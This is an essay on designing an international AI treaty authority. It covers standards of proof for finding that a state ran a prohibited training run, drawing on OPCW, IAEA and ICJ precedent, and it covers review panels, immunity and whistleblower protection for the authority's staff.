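The OPCW team that identifies the users of chemical weapons in Syria decides whether there are "reasonable grounds" to believe that a state was responsible. This standard requires much less certainty than a criminal conviction, and commissions of inquiry often use it because they cannot compel witnesses or search buildings. In April 2020 the team concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin and chlorine on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. A year later the OPCW's members voted by 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's right to vote in the organization. The standard seems adequate for a penalty that members can reverse, but people can still dispute how staff weighed the evidence, as they did over an attack in Douma.

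The IAEA's statute sets no standard of proof for non-compliance. Its board decides by vote after reading the director-general's reports. Under the usual safeguards agreement, the board can also report a state to the Security Council when the agency cannot verify that no nuclear material has gone missing, so a state's failure to provide information can count against it. Iran is the most important example of this.

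| Board decision on Iran | For | Against | Abstaining | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding of non-compliance, 24 September 2005 | 22 | 1 | 12 | The board postponed a report to the Security Council |
| Report to the Security Council, 4 February 2006 | 27 | 3 | 5 | UN demands to stop enrichment, then sanctions from December 2006 |
| Finding of non-compliance, 12 June 2025 | 19 | 3 | 11 | Israel began bombing Iran the next day |
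| Report to the Security Council, 9 September 2026 | 23 | 3 | 8 | Russia and China can veto any new sanctions |

The 2005 finding had a firm factual basis, since Iran had hidden uranium enrichment and other nuclear work from the agency for many years and admitted much of it once inspectors began investigating. The 2025 finding concerned Iran's failure to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites after years of investigation by the agency, according to Arab News' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The board did not find in either case that Iran was building a bomb. Days after Israel's attack began, the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said on CNN that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to make a nuclear weapon.

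Israel had been planning its attack for months, so the vote is very unlikely to have caused it. But the timing made it easy for the public to mistake a finding about unexplained traces for proof of a weapons programme. A charter could reduce that risk by requiring every breach finding to list what the evidence does not establish.

The strikes also made later proof harder to get. AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026) explains that the agency had calculated before the strikes that Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to the level needed for a bomb, and has since been unable to confirm what happened to it. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) quotes Iran's ambassador as saying that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible". Reuters correspondent Francois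 Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reported on 19 November that inspectors were still shut out and that Western governments were accusing Iran of "stonewalling". Iran has an obvious reason to hide what is left, but some of the damage is real, and inspectors cannot tell from outside how much each accounts for the lack of access.

The International Court of Justice demands stronger proof than either body when a charge is grave. In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain could not search Albania for evidence, so the court let it rely on inferences that left no room for reasonable doubt. In 1949 the court concluded that Albania must have known about the minefield. It rejected the more serious claim that Yugoslavia had laid the mines with Albania's help, because Britain had not proved it with the certainty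 such a charge required. In 2007, in Bosnia's case against Serbia, the court said that charges of exceptional gravity need evidence that is "fully conclusive". It found that Serbia had failed to prevent genocide at Srebrenica, but did not find that Serbia had committed it.

States can prove a treaty violation under a demanding test, though it takes a long time. On 19 November 2026, seven years after The Gambia brought the case, the International Court of Justice ruled by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya, a mainly Muslim minority, in 2017. The judges inferred intent from the pattern of killing and other violence only because they considered it the sole reasonable explanation, according to Mail & Guardian's *ICJ finds Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya in historic ruling* (2026). They also held that a state can have that intent while pursuing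 a military aim, so Myanmar's claim to be fighting insurgents did not clear it. The judgment, *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), has 24 paragraphs on the reports of outside fact-finders and a separate passage on Myanmar's failure to cooperate.

An AI authority could not wait seven years, but it can borrow the court's way of reasoning. Before the assessors infer a secret training run from missing chips and unusual power use, they should have to list the other explanations and say why each one fails. The MIRI draft's presumption about intent should work the same way, shifting the burden to the accused state but letting that state show that it was only training a weather model.

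### Raising the standard with the severity of the response

Different decisions need different standards of proof, because a standard strict enough for bombing a state would be too strict for asking it a question. Let *p* be the probability that a state is cheating, *H* the harm of failing to act if it is, and *C* the harm of acting if it is not. Acting does less expected harm than holding back when *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, that is, when *p* is greater than *C* / (*C* + *H*).

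A request for clarification does almost no harm to an innocent state. If ignoring a real cheat would be 99 times as harmful as troubling an honest operator, a 1% probability of cheating is enough to justify a request, so inspectors could send one after the first alarm. If bombing an innocent country would be nine times as harmful as letting a real cheat carry on for another month, the attacker should be at least 90% sure that the country is cheating. Nobody can measure these harms exactly, so a treaty's drafters would have to describe the required level of certainty in words.

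| Response | Proof required | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Request for clarification | One alert that staff cannot explain | Secretariat |
| Inspection of a suspected site | Specific, credible information that the host state has not explained | Director-general, or a founder using its own quota |
| Temporary halt at the site, for up to 14 days | Reasonable grounds, from two independent kinds of evidence | Director-general, with review by the panel within three days |
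| Breach finding, surrender of chips or sanctions | Clear and convincing evidence, after the accused state has replied | Panel on the facts, council on the penalty |
| Protective action | Fully conclusive evidence of a prohibited run, and no milder way to stop it in time | Council, or a party alone in an emergency |

In the earlier example, two independent failed tests made cheating 89% likely. That would be more than enough to justify a temporary halt, but the panel would want to hear from the accused state before recording a breach. A third independent failed test would make it almost certain that a prohibited run was under way, but before using force, the parties would still have to show that nothing else could stop it.

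The ladder differs most from the draft in who decides. The panel could send its statement of facts to every party even when a founder blocked the council from acting on it. Other governments could then impose their own sanctions with some confidence that the facts were sound. Much of the evidence would come from intelligence services, so the panel's members, like the judges, would need security clearance. The accused state should receive at least a summary detailed enough to answer, and a breach finding should never rest only on evidence the state was not allowed to answer.

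The strongest objection to the scheme is that certainty may come too late. If the danger is extinction, as Scher and colleagues fear, *H* might be a thousand times *C*. The formula would then justify acting at a probability of 0.1%, and a government that followed it literally would bomb all 54 sites after the first round of alarms, even though about 50 of them were honest. That result is wrong because it rests on the wrong values of *H* and *C*. *H* has to account for the chance that this particular run would produce a superintelligence and the chance that an attack would prevent it, and both may be small. DeepSeek-V3 had already passed the prohibited level of computation without catastrophe, so *H* for a run just above that level is far smaller than the harm of extinction. *C* has to include the possibility that an attack on an innocent nuclear power starts a nuclear war, or that the victim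 and its allies abandon the treaty and race to build advanced AI.

The time available also depends on the size of the run. With 10,000 H100s, a run a hundred times larger than the prohibited level would take nearly four months at full speed, which is long enough for an inspection, a reply and a ruling. Better algorithms would shorten this breakout time, the time a state needs to complete a forbidden run once it decides to. One test of any monitoring scheme, raised in War on the Rocks, is whether it would detect a violation soon enough to be useful, and the answer could change from year to year. The panel should recalculate breakout times at least once a year and shorten its own deadlines if breakout times fall.

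When a case is too urgent to wait for certainty, the best option is a temporary halt. Inspectors could slow the links between chips or cut the power while they looked for more evidence. If they were wrong, an honest company would lose a couple of weeks' work, and the authority could compensate it. The MIRI draft lets the secretariat pause declared training runs, but it has no similar provision for halting work at a suspected site before a breach finding.

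If a state refuses both the halt and the inspectors, its refusal should count against it, but not as proof. Suppose that cheating states refuse 80% of the time and honest states refuse 20% of the time, perhaps because the site does secret military work. Refusal then multiplies the odds of cheating by four, which would raise the probability of cheating after a single alarm from 8% to about 26%. That is enough to demand managed access or restrict new chip deliveries, but far too little to justify an attack. A state that turned down every offer, including a visit by inspectors from a country it trusted, would look much more suspicious than one that refused a single team.

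The ladder would still not resolve some dangerous cases. A state could hide a very large site, refuse every visit and leave its rivals 60% sure that it had broken the treaty. The ladder would not permit force, and if the rivals were right, the delay might be disastrous. Scher and colleagues concede that no agreement can stop a government from doing what it thinks its security requires. But a charter can make the government answer for a mistake. In 1988, after a mine damaged an American frigate in the Persian Gulf, the United States destroyed Iranian oil platforms. In 2003, fifteen years later, the International Court of Justice held that the United States had to prove Iran's responsibility, and it called the evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive".

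The treaty could instead require a party that took protective action without a council decision to give its evidence to the panel within 48 hours. The panel could have 30 days to report on whether the evidence met the standard. If it found that nothing prohibited had happened at the site, the attacker would owe compensation for the damage and any deaths. This would not deter a government that sincerely expected a catastrophe, but it might deter one that only wanted to destroy a competitor's data centre.

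## Hearing complaints against the authority's decisions

The authority would make most of its decisions without accusing anyone of breaking the treaty. Inspectors might pause a training run because of a worrying test result, or the secretariat might ban a line of research, even though the company or scientist had followed every rule. People harmed by a national regulator's mistake in such a decision can usually ask a court to correct it, but people harmed by an international organization usually cannot.

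### Why there is usually no court

International organizations have immunity from suit in national courts, which is an obstacle to hearing complaints against them. States grant this immunity in the founding treaty or in an agreement with the host country, so that no government can control the organization through its own judges. An AI authority would need the same protection, because without it a judge in Texas could order inspectors to let a training run continue while a judge in Shanghai ordered them to stop it.

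An international organization's legal immunity can leave people it harms without compensation. In October 2010 UN peacekeepers from Nepal brought cholera to Haiti, and the epidemic killed about 10,000 people. Victims asked the UN for compensation, and sued in New York after it refused in 2013 to consider their claims. The 1946 convention that gives the UN its immunity also requires it to provide some way of settling private claims, and the victims argued that the UN could not rely on its immunity without meeting that requirement. An American appeals court rejected the argument in 2016. People harmed by an AI monitoring authority could be left in the same position if its charter requires a remedy but doesn't make immunity depend on providing one.

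The United States gives some international organizations less protection from lawsuits. In 2019 the Supreme Court let Indian fishermen proceed with a suit against the World Bank's private lending arm. It ruled that organizations whose immunity comes from a 1945 statute have only as much immunity as foreign governments, which people can sue over commercial activities. Lower courts later dismissed the case on other grounds. The ruling would do little to help an AI company sue the authority for pausing a training run, because that is a regulatory act.

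### Waite and Kennedy

European judges have attached a condition to immunity, and the leading judgment is the European Court of Human Rights' *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999). Richard Waite and Terry Kennedy, two British programmers, had worked since 1977 at the European Space Agency's operations centre in Darmstadt under contracts with outside companies. When their contracts ended in 1990, they sued the agency, arguing that German law on temporary workers had made them its employees. The agency claimed immunity, and the German courts dismissed the case without deciding whether the two men were its employees.

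The two men complained that Germany had denied them access to a court, which the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees. The judges replied that states may limit this right if the limit has a legitimate aim, is proportionate to that aim and leaves the essence of the right intact. Immunity had a legitimate aim, since it keeps organizations free from interference by individual governments. To decide whether it was proportionate, the judges asked whether the men had "reasonable alternative means" of protecting their rights. They found that the men did, since they could have gone to the agency's independent appeals board, which could decide for itself whether they counted as staff, or sued the companies that had hired them out. The court unanimously found no violation, but it warned that states cannot escape their human-rights duties by handing powers to an international organization.

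The European Commission of Human Rights, which then examined cases before the court did, had been much more divided, finding no violation by 17 votes to 15. One dissent, available in the legal database Lexploria, argued that immunity exists only to spare organizations from having to litigate in national courts against their will, and that this did not justify removing the dispute from judicial review.

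National courts have since enforced the condition. Morgan-Foster (2026), in *Towards a universal law governing the international civil service*, describes how France's highest civil court refused immunity to the African Development Bank in 2005 because the bank had no internal way to hear staff disputes. In 2009, Belgium's highest civil court refused immunity to the Western European Union because the organization's appeals commission was not independent enough.

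Both cases concerned employment, and the condition seems weaker where security is at stake. In 2013 the European Court of Human Rights accepted that Dutch courts could dismiss a suit against the UN by relatives of men murdered at Srebrenica, although the relatives had no other way to pursue the UN. The judges gave weight to the Security Council's powers over peace and security. An AI authority that could recommend military force might claim similar treatment.

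The convention binds only European states, so the authority's legal incentive to offer a good complaints procedure would depend on where it has its headquarters. Austrian courts might question the immunity of an authority in Vienna that lacked one, but an authority in New York or Beijing would not face that pressure.

### How Kadi got his money back

A person who cannot sue an international organization can sometimes sue the governments that carry out its decisions. In October 2001 a committee of the UN Security Council added Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, to its list of people linked to al-Qaida, and all UN members had to freeze his assets. Nobody gave him a hearing or showed him the evidence. He could not sue the committee, so he sued the European Union over the regulation that froze his money in Europe.

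In 2008 the EU's highest court annulled the asset-freezing regulation as it applied to Kadi, because the EU had violated his rights to a defence, judicial protection and property. The judges ruled only on the EU measure, not on the Security Council decision it implemented. The EU then sent Kadi a short summary of the reasons and froze his assets again. EU judges annulled that measure too, and in 2013 the highest court upheld their decision because no evidence supported the allegations.

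The Security Council had a strong reason to respond, because its sanctions would stop working if courts kept striking down the national measures. In December 2009 it created an ombudsperson to review requests for removal from the list. At first the ombudsperson could only advise the committee. Since 2011 a recommendation to remove someone has taken effect after 60 days unless the committee unanimously rejects it or a member refers the case to the Security Council, where a permanent member can block the removal. In October 2012, after the ombudsperson had reviewed his case, the committee removed Kadi, who had been on the list for almost eleven years.

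By September 2024 the committee had decided 102 cases through this process, granting 71 requests and denying 31 (United Nations, 2024). An earlier report counted 65 successes in 88 cases (United Nations, 2021), so only six of the next 14 requests succeeded. The weakest listings may have been challenged first, but the figures do not show whether that explains the drop.

The ombudsperson interviews the petitioner, questions governments and does independent research, according to the United Nations. But the office covers only the Islamic State and al-Qaida sanctions list. People on the other UN sanctions lists must apply to the Focal Point, the United Nations notes, and that office does not make recommendations that take effect by default. The ombudsperson's mandate runs until June 2027, according to Security Council Report's *S/RES/2734*, so a permanent member could end it by vetoing a renewal.

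### What existing complaint bodies offer

The ombudsperson is one of several models that drafters could copy.

| Body | Who may complain, and about what | Who decides | Does the result bind? | How long it takes | Record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UN ombudsperson | People and groups on the Islamic State and al-Qaida list, about their listing | A committee of Security Council members, on the ombudsperson's recommendation | Removal takes effect by default | About 8 to 12 months | 71 of 102 requests granted by September 2024 |
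| World Bank Inspection Panel | Two or more people affected by a project, about harm from breaches of the Bank's own policies | Three panel members report; the Bank's directors choose the response | No | Often a year or more for a full investigation | About 130 requests in its first 25 years, of which it investigated roughly a quarter |
| Commission for the Control of INTERPOL's Files | Anyone, about data that INTERPOL, the police organization, may hold on them | A chamber of five | Yes, on INTERPOL | Four months for access to data, nine for correction or deletion | Roughly half of the complaints it decides succeed, though the share varies by year |
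| OPCW confidentiality commission | Member states, about leaks of their secrets | Twenty people whom the member states choose | Only if both sides accept the outcome | Untested | No known cases |
| Arbitration under IAEA safeguards agreements | The inspected state or the IAEA, about how to interpret or apply their agreement | Three arbitrators | Yes, on both sides | Up to about two months to appoint arbitrators; no deadline for a ruling | No known cases |

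In the two bodies that have had no cases, only governments can complain. A chemical company whose formula an inspector leaked would have to persuade its government to challenge the OPCW, and the Chemical Weapons Convention exempts the organization from liability for leaks by its staff. The director-general can discipline the inspector and, in serious cases, waive the inspector's immunity, but neither step compensates the company. The lack of cases may mean that leaks are rare, or that governments prefer not to quarrel with inspectors over a single firm's losses.

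The IAEA's arbitration clause excludes the decision most likely to lead to sanctions. If the agency's board finds that it cannot verify that all of a state's nuclear material is accounted for, the state cannot take that finding to arbitration. Drafters of an AI treaty would probably face demands for the same exception. They could accept it for breach findings, which have their own procedure, and refuse it for decisions about companies and researchers.

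The World Bank's Inspection Panel shows that a body can have influence without binding powers. Its first case, in 1994, concerned the Arun III dam in Nepal, and the Bank withdrew from the project the following year. But the dam's opponents could also appeal to newspapers and donor governments. A company that complained about a secret test result would find it harder to win public support, so it would need a ruling that bound the secretariat.

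INTERPOL's commission is the closest model, because anyone can apply to it and its decisions bind the organization. But its members serve part-time and meet only a few times a year. None of the bodies in the table could rule within days on a complaint about a paused training run.

### How the WTO lost its appeal judges

Until December 2019 the World Trade Organization had one of the strongest courts in international law. A government that lost a trade case could appeal to the Appellate Body, whose seven members heard appeals in groups of three. They served four-year terms, renewable once, and WTO members appointed them by consensus.

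In 2016 the United States blocked the reappointment of Seung Wha Chang, a South Korean judge on the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, and from 2017 it blocked every new appointment. It argued that the judges invented obligations that member governments had never accepted, missed their 90-day deadline and kept working on cases after their terms had ended. Some other governments shared parts of this criticism, but most wanted to fill the seats while they discussed reform. The terms of two of the last three judges ended on 10 December 2019, leaving too few to hear new appeals.

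The lack of appeal judges also weakened the rulings of the WTO's lower panels. A panel's ruling does not take effect while an appeal is pending, so a losing government could now appeal to a body with no judges and avoid complying indefinitely. Indonesia did this in December 2022, after the European Union won a case against Indonesia's ban on nickel ore exports. In 2020 the EU, China and others had set up a substitute arbitration system, but the United States did not join it.

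The UN ombudsperson's office also stood empty for almost a year, from 2017 to 2018, without any government having to veto a candidate in public. An AI charter should therefore keep its judges' seats filled even if governments do nothing. Judges could stay in office until their successors arrive, and the president of the International Court of Justice could fill any seat left empty for 60 days. IAEA safeguards agreements already give the president a similar power when one side fails to name an arbitrator.

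The charter should also address Washington's criticism, because governments that feel cheated by judges will find some other way to obstruct them. It should narrowly define what the judges may decide. If the parties think the judges have misread a rule, they should be able to change it for future cases by a two-thirds vote, without reopening the case already decided.

### A company whose run the secretariat pauses

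Suppose the authority has approved the Brazilian company's training run of 10^23 FLOP. Halfway through, a test suggests that the model is better at writing malicious software than the inspectors expected, and the secretariat orders a pause. Article IV of the MIRI draft allows this when monitoring reveals worrying capabilities or behaviour, and the pause lasts until the secretariat "deems it safe" to continue. The article does not require the secretariat to give reasons or hear the company.

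The company cannot appeal, because only parties can use the dispute process in Article XI. Brazil could raise a concern on its behalf or ask the governing council to look at the case, but the article sets no deadline for the secretariat or the council.

The quickest remedy in the draft is a founder's veto, which would let either Washington or Beijing end the pause at once. An American company could ask its own government for a veto, but the Brazilian company would have to ask a foreign government whose companies might compete with it. A founder also would not have to give a safety reason for its veto, and could free a favoured company from a justified pause.

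The veto would not protect American and Chinese companies from each other's inspectors. If the Chinese inspector refused without good reason to approve an American run, Washington could not veto the refusal, because the inspector would be acting for China and not for the secretariat. An impartial appeal would protect the companies in such cases, so the founders have a selfish reason to accept one.

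### A researcher whose work becomes illegal

Suppose a computer scientist in Toronto has found a way to halve the computation needed to train models that read medical scans. The secretariat has classed her work as controlled research, which Canada monitors but allows. The secretariat then decides that her method would also greatly reduce the computation needed to train general-purpose models, and reclassifies the work as banned. Nobody in any country that has joined the treaty may now fund, teach or publish it, and Canada must punish anyone who continues the research.

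Unlike the company, the researcher can use Article VIII to ask the secretariat's research division to clarify or move the boundary between controlled and banned work. But the division that banned her method would answer the request, and the draft sets no deadline for a reply. If the division refused, she would need a founder's veto to overturn the ban, unless it was an emergency measure that lapsed after thirty days.

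If Canada prosecuted her, she could also defend herself before a Canadian judge, because the authority's immunity does not protect a government that enforces its decisions. As in Kadi's case, the judge could strike down the Canadian measure without ruling on the authority's. The research would then be legal in Canada, and Canada would be breaking the treaty. Courts elsewhere might also strike down their own countries' measures, each by its own standards. A fair hearing before the authority would give national judges less reason to intervene, so anyone who wants the ban to hold should want researchers to have one.

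Scher and colleagues recognise that restricting research is legally difficult in the United States. They note that the courts never settled whether the government can restrict nuclear information that private citizens create, because the government dropped its 1979 case against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to reveal how a hydrogen bomb works. As a precedent for restricting research, they cite the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets US agencies order inventors to keep patent applications secret. Inventors can appeal such an order to the secretary of commerce and claim compensation. Scher and colleagues' draft adopts a similar restriction but provides for neither appeals nor compensation.

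The omission may not be deliberate. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the earlier version on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, describes its drafters as "not well-versed in international law". Scher and colleagues also expect experts to review their text.

*A Narrow Path* goes further and proposes an International AI Tribunal alongside its other international institutions. This would separate the people who make the rules from those who judge disputes about them. The tribunal would help the company and the researcher only if they could bring cases themselves. If only governments could, Brazil and Canada would still decide whether the complaints were heard.

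In an online discussion of the plan, one reader suggested letting the regulator control the switch that shuts down an AI system, and letting companies sue for damages if it used the switch needlessly. The regulator could still act quickly, but the authority would have to give up some of its immunity from lawsuits, and damages would not help a researcher who wanted her work back more than money.

### A review panel that can rule in days

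The charter could create a standing review panel of fifteen people, some of them judges and others engineers who have trained large models. Any company, university or individual directly affected by a decision could complain without a government's help. The panel would hear complaints about pauses, refusals to approve a training run, research classifications and leaks of confidential information. It would not set the training limits or decide whether a state had broken the treaty.

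Three members, drawn by lot, would hear each case. The draw would exclude nationals of the complainant's country and of any country whose inspector made the decision. They would ask whether the decision followed the charter, whether the evidence supported it and whether a milder measure would have been enough. They should not simply replace the inspectors' technical judgment with their own. In the Brazilian case, they might accept that the model was worrying but let training continue with a test every two days.

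If the charter did not cover an issue, the panel could apply general principles of law, such as the right to be heard. In *Report on General Principles as applied by International Administrative Tribunals*, Thévenot-Werner (2026) concludes that these principles bind international organizations and rank above their internal rules. She drew on answers from nine tribunals that hear staff disputes and from the EU's General Court. The panel could extend this reasoning to companies and researchers, but the charter should list the main rights so that nobody has to argue that they apply.

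All fifteen members would need security clearance before the first case, since vetting could take months. A founder could abuse the vetting to keep out judges it disliked, so the charter should limit how many candidates each founder may reject. When evidence is too secret to show the complainant, a cleared lawyer could see it and argue on the complainant's behalf, as special advocates do in British immigration cases involving national security. The complainant, like a state accused of a breach, should still receive a summary of it specific enough to answer.

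A complaint should leave in place whichever situation is easier to undo. The deadlines below are suggestions.

| Decision | Deadline for a ruling | What happens meanwhile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pause of a training run | Three days for a first ruling by one member, ten for a full ruling | The run stays paused |
| Refusal to approve a run | Thirty days | The run does not start |
| Order to send code or data away from the site | Ten days | The material stays on site |
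| Reclassification of research as banned | Sixty days | The researcher may not continue or publish, but nobody may punish her for earlier work |

The Brazilian case shows why the pause should continue. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, 100 H100s would complete a run of 10^23 FLOP in just under 12 days. If filing a complaint lifted the pause halfway through, the company would finish training within six days, before the panel gave its full ruling. Keeping the pause would cost the company much less than losing the run, because developers save copies of a model during training and the run could resume where it had stopped. If renting an H100 cost $3 an hour, 100 idle chips would cost $72,000 over ten days.

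The authority should repay those costs if the pause was unlawful. Pausing a whole class of a hundred such runs for thirty days would cost about $22 million in idle chips, roughly 4% of a budget the size of the IAEA's. The charter could cap total payments each year and exclude lost profits, which would be much larger and harder to prove. Otherwise the secretariat might hesitate to stop a dangerous run because of the compensation it could owe.

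The rulings must also bind the states that fund the authority. In 1946 the League of Nations' staff tribunal ruled for thirteen dismissed officials, but the League's Assembly of member states refused to pay them, as Morgan-Foster recounts. In 1954, however, the International Court of Justice found that the UN General Assembly could create a staff tribunal that the UN Charter did not mention, and that it had to honour the tribunal's awards. An AI authority's council might therefore be able to create a review panel on its own, but a later council could abolish it, so putting the panel in the authority's charter would be safer.

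The founders would probably demand some power to overrule the panel. They could have a version of the ombudsperson's rule, under which a ruling takes effect unless the whole council rejects it and publishes its reasons. In a council of two, the United States and China would both have to agree to reject a ruling. Each should also lose its veto over pauses of its own companies' runs, because those companies could go to the panel instead. The founders would resist losing this veto more than anything else in the design.

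One further clause would prevent the outcome that the Haitian victims faced:

> The Authority is immune from suit in national courts over any decision that the Review Panel can review. If the Panel does not rule within the time allowed by this Charter, the complainant may sue the Authority for damages in the courts of its host state. No national court may suspend or reverse a decision of the Authority.

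The clause would give governments that value the authority's immunity a reason to keep the panel staffed. A hostile founder might still want the authority to be sued, but the cap on payments would limit the damage, and no national judge could restart a training run.

### Whether complaints would be used to cause delay

Under the rules above, a complaint would not restart a run, reopen a banned field or keep inspectors out of a building. A company could gain time by complaining only when the secretariat wanted to take its code away, and even then inspectors could go on examining the code where it was. Supporters of a strict treaty may reasonably fear that companies would bury the secretariat in complaints, or that a state would use them to shield a secret project while it finished training, since appeals have caused similar delays at the WTO. Those delays happen because filing an appeal there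 suspends the ruling.

Complaints would still take up inspectors' time. A small filing fee, refunded to those who win, would discourage frivolous ones, and the panel could reject a repeated complaint that offered nothing new. If the secretariat lost case after case, the way it made decisions might be at fault, and the complaints would at least have helped the council find a problem it needed to fix.

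The harder objection is that the panel might release a model that turned out to be dangerous. Scher and colleagues set the prohibited level at 10^24 FLOP because they expect models below it to be safe with current algorithms, so a wrong ruling on a run of 10^23 FLOP should rarely be catastrophic. That protection would weaken if algorithms improved despite the research ban. The panel should therefore let a pause continue whenever the secretariat has measured a specific dangerous ability, even if the measurement is uncertain. Some harmless runs would stay paused as a result, and the companies could not claim compensation because the pauses would be lawful.

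## Internal oversight and protection for staff who report wrongdoing

The review panel would help people outside the authority, but some abuses are visible only from inside. An inspector might notice that a colleague had copied a developer's code, or that a manager had softened a report to please Washington or Beijing. The authority would need people whose job is to look for such abuses, and rules to protect the staff who report them.

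### The bodies that watch the staff

Large international organizations divide this work among several bodies. The table describes the UN's.

| Body | What it does | Limit on its power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal auditors | Check spending and whether managers follow the rules | Cannot make managers act |
| Investigators | Gather evidence of suspected misconduct | Cannot punish anyone |
| Evaluators | Judge whether a programme achieves its aims | Cannot change the programme |
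| Ethics office | Advises staff in confidence and reviews claims of retaliation | Can only recommend a remedy |
| Ombudsman | Helps staff and managers settle disputes informally | Cannot impose a settlement |
| External auditors | Examine the accounts for the member states | Can only report what they find |
| Staff tribunals | Rule on disputes between staff and the organization | Act only when somebody brings a case |

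The first three jobs belong to the Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS), which had a budget of about $61 million in 2023 and has 325 staff, according to the UN Evaluation Group's *Institution Background*. Its powers come from a UN bulletin, *Establishment of the Office of Internal Oversight Services* (1994). The office can open any audit or investigation within its mandate without asking permission, and its staff have a right to see any record. Its head serves one non-renewable five-year term. The secretary-general can dismiss the head only for cause and with the General Assembly's agreement.

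The UN's Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS) reports to both the secretary-general and the General Assembly. It works under the secretary-general's authority, and he makes the final decision if a manager rejects one of its recommendations. But he must pass its annual report to the Assembly unchanged, with any comments kept separate. The report must list the recommendations he rejected, his reasons, and every occasion on which someone refused to give the office information. The secretary-general also proposes the office's budget, even though the office investigates the organization he runs. The Assembly approves that budget, which has its own section, so a cut is easy to see.

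This arrangement is weakest when the suspect is the head of the organization. *Review of whistle-blower policies and practices in United Nations system organizations* (Cronin and Afifi, 2018), a report by the UN system's outside inspectorate, the Joint Inspection Unit, rated 23 policies on protection from retaliation. Only three fully explained how to report misconduct by the organization's head or its chief of oversight. The IAEA had no such provision at the end of 2017. It also offered no outside appeal to staff whose retaliation claims it had rejected.

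### What happens to staff who report

Cronin and Afifi's review of 28 organizations is the broadest evidence on retaliation in the UN system. They interviewed 408 people, 17 of whom had reported misconduct or retaliation, and received 15,862 replies to a staff survey. The organizations emailed the survey to all their personnel, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to answer. The inspectors also could not check the 17 accounts without exposing the people who gave them.

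In the survey, 45% of respondents said they had seen misconduct in the past five years, and 47% of those had reported it. Of the people who had reported misconduct or taken part in an audit or investigation, 12.8% said they had suffered retaliation, and only 40% of those had reported the retaliation. If these percentages hold for all the respondents, at least 430 of them believed they had suffered retaliation. The 18 organizations that supplied figures recorded only 278 complaints of retaliation from 2012 to 2016, and investigators confirmed 20 of them. Since the survey reached only about a tenth of the workforce, either many people wrongly believed they had suffered retaliation or the official channels missed most of it, and probably both are true to some extent.

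Staff who went to a tribunal did better. The ILO's tribunal, which heard Bustani's case, had decided 66% of retaliation-related cases for the employee, and every one came from an organization without an independent appeal. Medium-sized organizations, a group that includes the IAEA, lost 10 of their 13 cases across the UN system's tribunals. These numbers are small, and people with weak claims may have given up before reaching a tribunal.

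More recent figures come from the UN Ethics Office's *Activities of the Ethics Office* (2026), which covers the UN Secretariat and some smaller bodies.

| Year | Enquiries about retaliation | First reviews completed | Cases sent for investigation | Retaliation established |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 128 | 34 | 3 | 0 |
| 2022 | 139 | 45 | 11 | 1 |
| 2023 | 184 | 40 | 3 | 4 |
| 2024 | 219 | 55 | 12 | 4 |
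| 2025 | 284 | 49 | 10 | 5 |

Enquiries more than doubled in four years, which could mean more retaliation or more trust in the office. About five in six claims ended at the first review, before any investigator saw them. If another UN agency's ethics office rejects a claim, the claimant can ask the chair of a panel of UN ethics chiefs to review the decision. The chair reversed 3 of 30 such decisions from 2021 to 2024, and 4 of 10 in 2025.

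The offices that protect staff are small. The Ethics Office had 12 posts in 2025 for an estimated 46,800 people. At UN Women, the UN's agency for gender equality, two people did this work until the senior one left in July 2025, while managers were still reviewing how to organise it (UN Women, 2026). *New Report Outlines Reforms for UN Ombuds Network* (Ombuds Blog, 2025) says a 2025 Joint Inspection Unit review of ombudsmen found progress over the past decade but also short-term contracts that weakened their independence.

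### How long a remedy takes

In 2007 James Wasserstrom, an American official in the UN mission in Kosovo, told UN investigators that he suspected senior colleagues of corruption. UN police then searched his home. He asked the Ethics Office for protection, but in 2008 it decided that he had not suffered retaliation. He went to the UN's staff court, which ruled for him in 2012. Cronin and Afifi credit that ruling with prompting the UN to rewrite its policy. But in 2014 the UN's appeal judges set the judgment aside, leaving Wasserstrom without a remedy seven years after his report. They reasoned that a staff court can review only decisions, and the Ethics Office only makes recommendations.

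Winning a case can also take a long time. On 15 January 2016 the European Patent Office dismissed Elizabeth Hardon, a leader of its staff union, partly for allegedly disclosing confidential material. The office's president had chosen a heavier penalty than its disciplinary committee proposed. Hardon was about to retire by the time the ILO's tribunal set the dismissal aside in June 2018, 29 months later. The tribunal ruled that the office had not shown that it had applied the required standard, proof beyond reasonable doubt. It awarded her €27,000 in damages and costs and sent the case back for a new decision, according to Kluwer Patent Blog (2018).

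### The dispute over Douma

Wasserstrom reported suspected corruption. Inspectors may also need protection when they think their organization has reached the wrong technical conclusion, as two OPCW inspectors did after an attack in Syria.

On 7 April 2018 an attack killed dozens of people in Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus. The United States, Britain and France blamed the Syrian government and bombed its facilities a week later. On 1 March 2019 an OPCW fact-finding team reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. According to Al-Bab's *Leaked OPCW documents* (2019), the team thought the gas could have come from two yellow cylinders found at the scene. Its mandate did not allow it to say who was responsible.

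In May 2019 a group of British academics who doubted the official account published an internal engineering assessment by a man the OPCW calls Inspector A. He thought it more probable that the cylinders were placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft, which would suggest that rebels had staged the scene. A second man, Inspector B, had complained that the report's conclusions did not match the findings of the scientists and investigators. In January 2020 one of the dissenters told an informal meeting of Security Council members, convened by Russia, that by July 2018 the team had "serious misgivings" that a chemical attack had occurred (UN, 2020). He added that he was not a whistleblower and wanted science and engineering to settle the matter.

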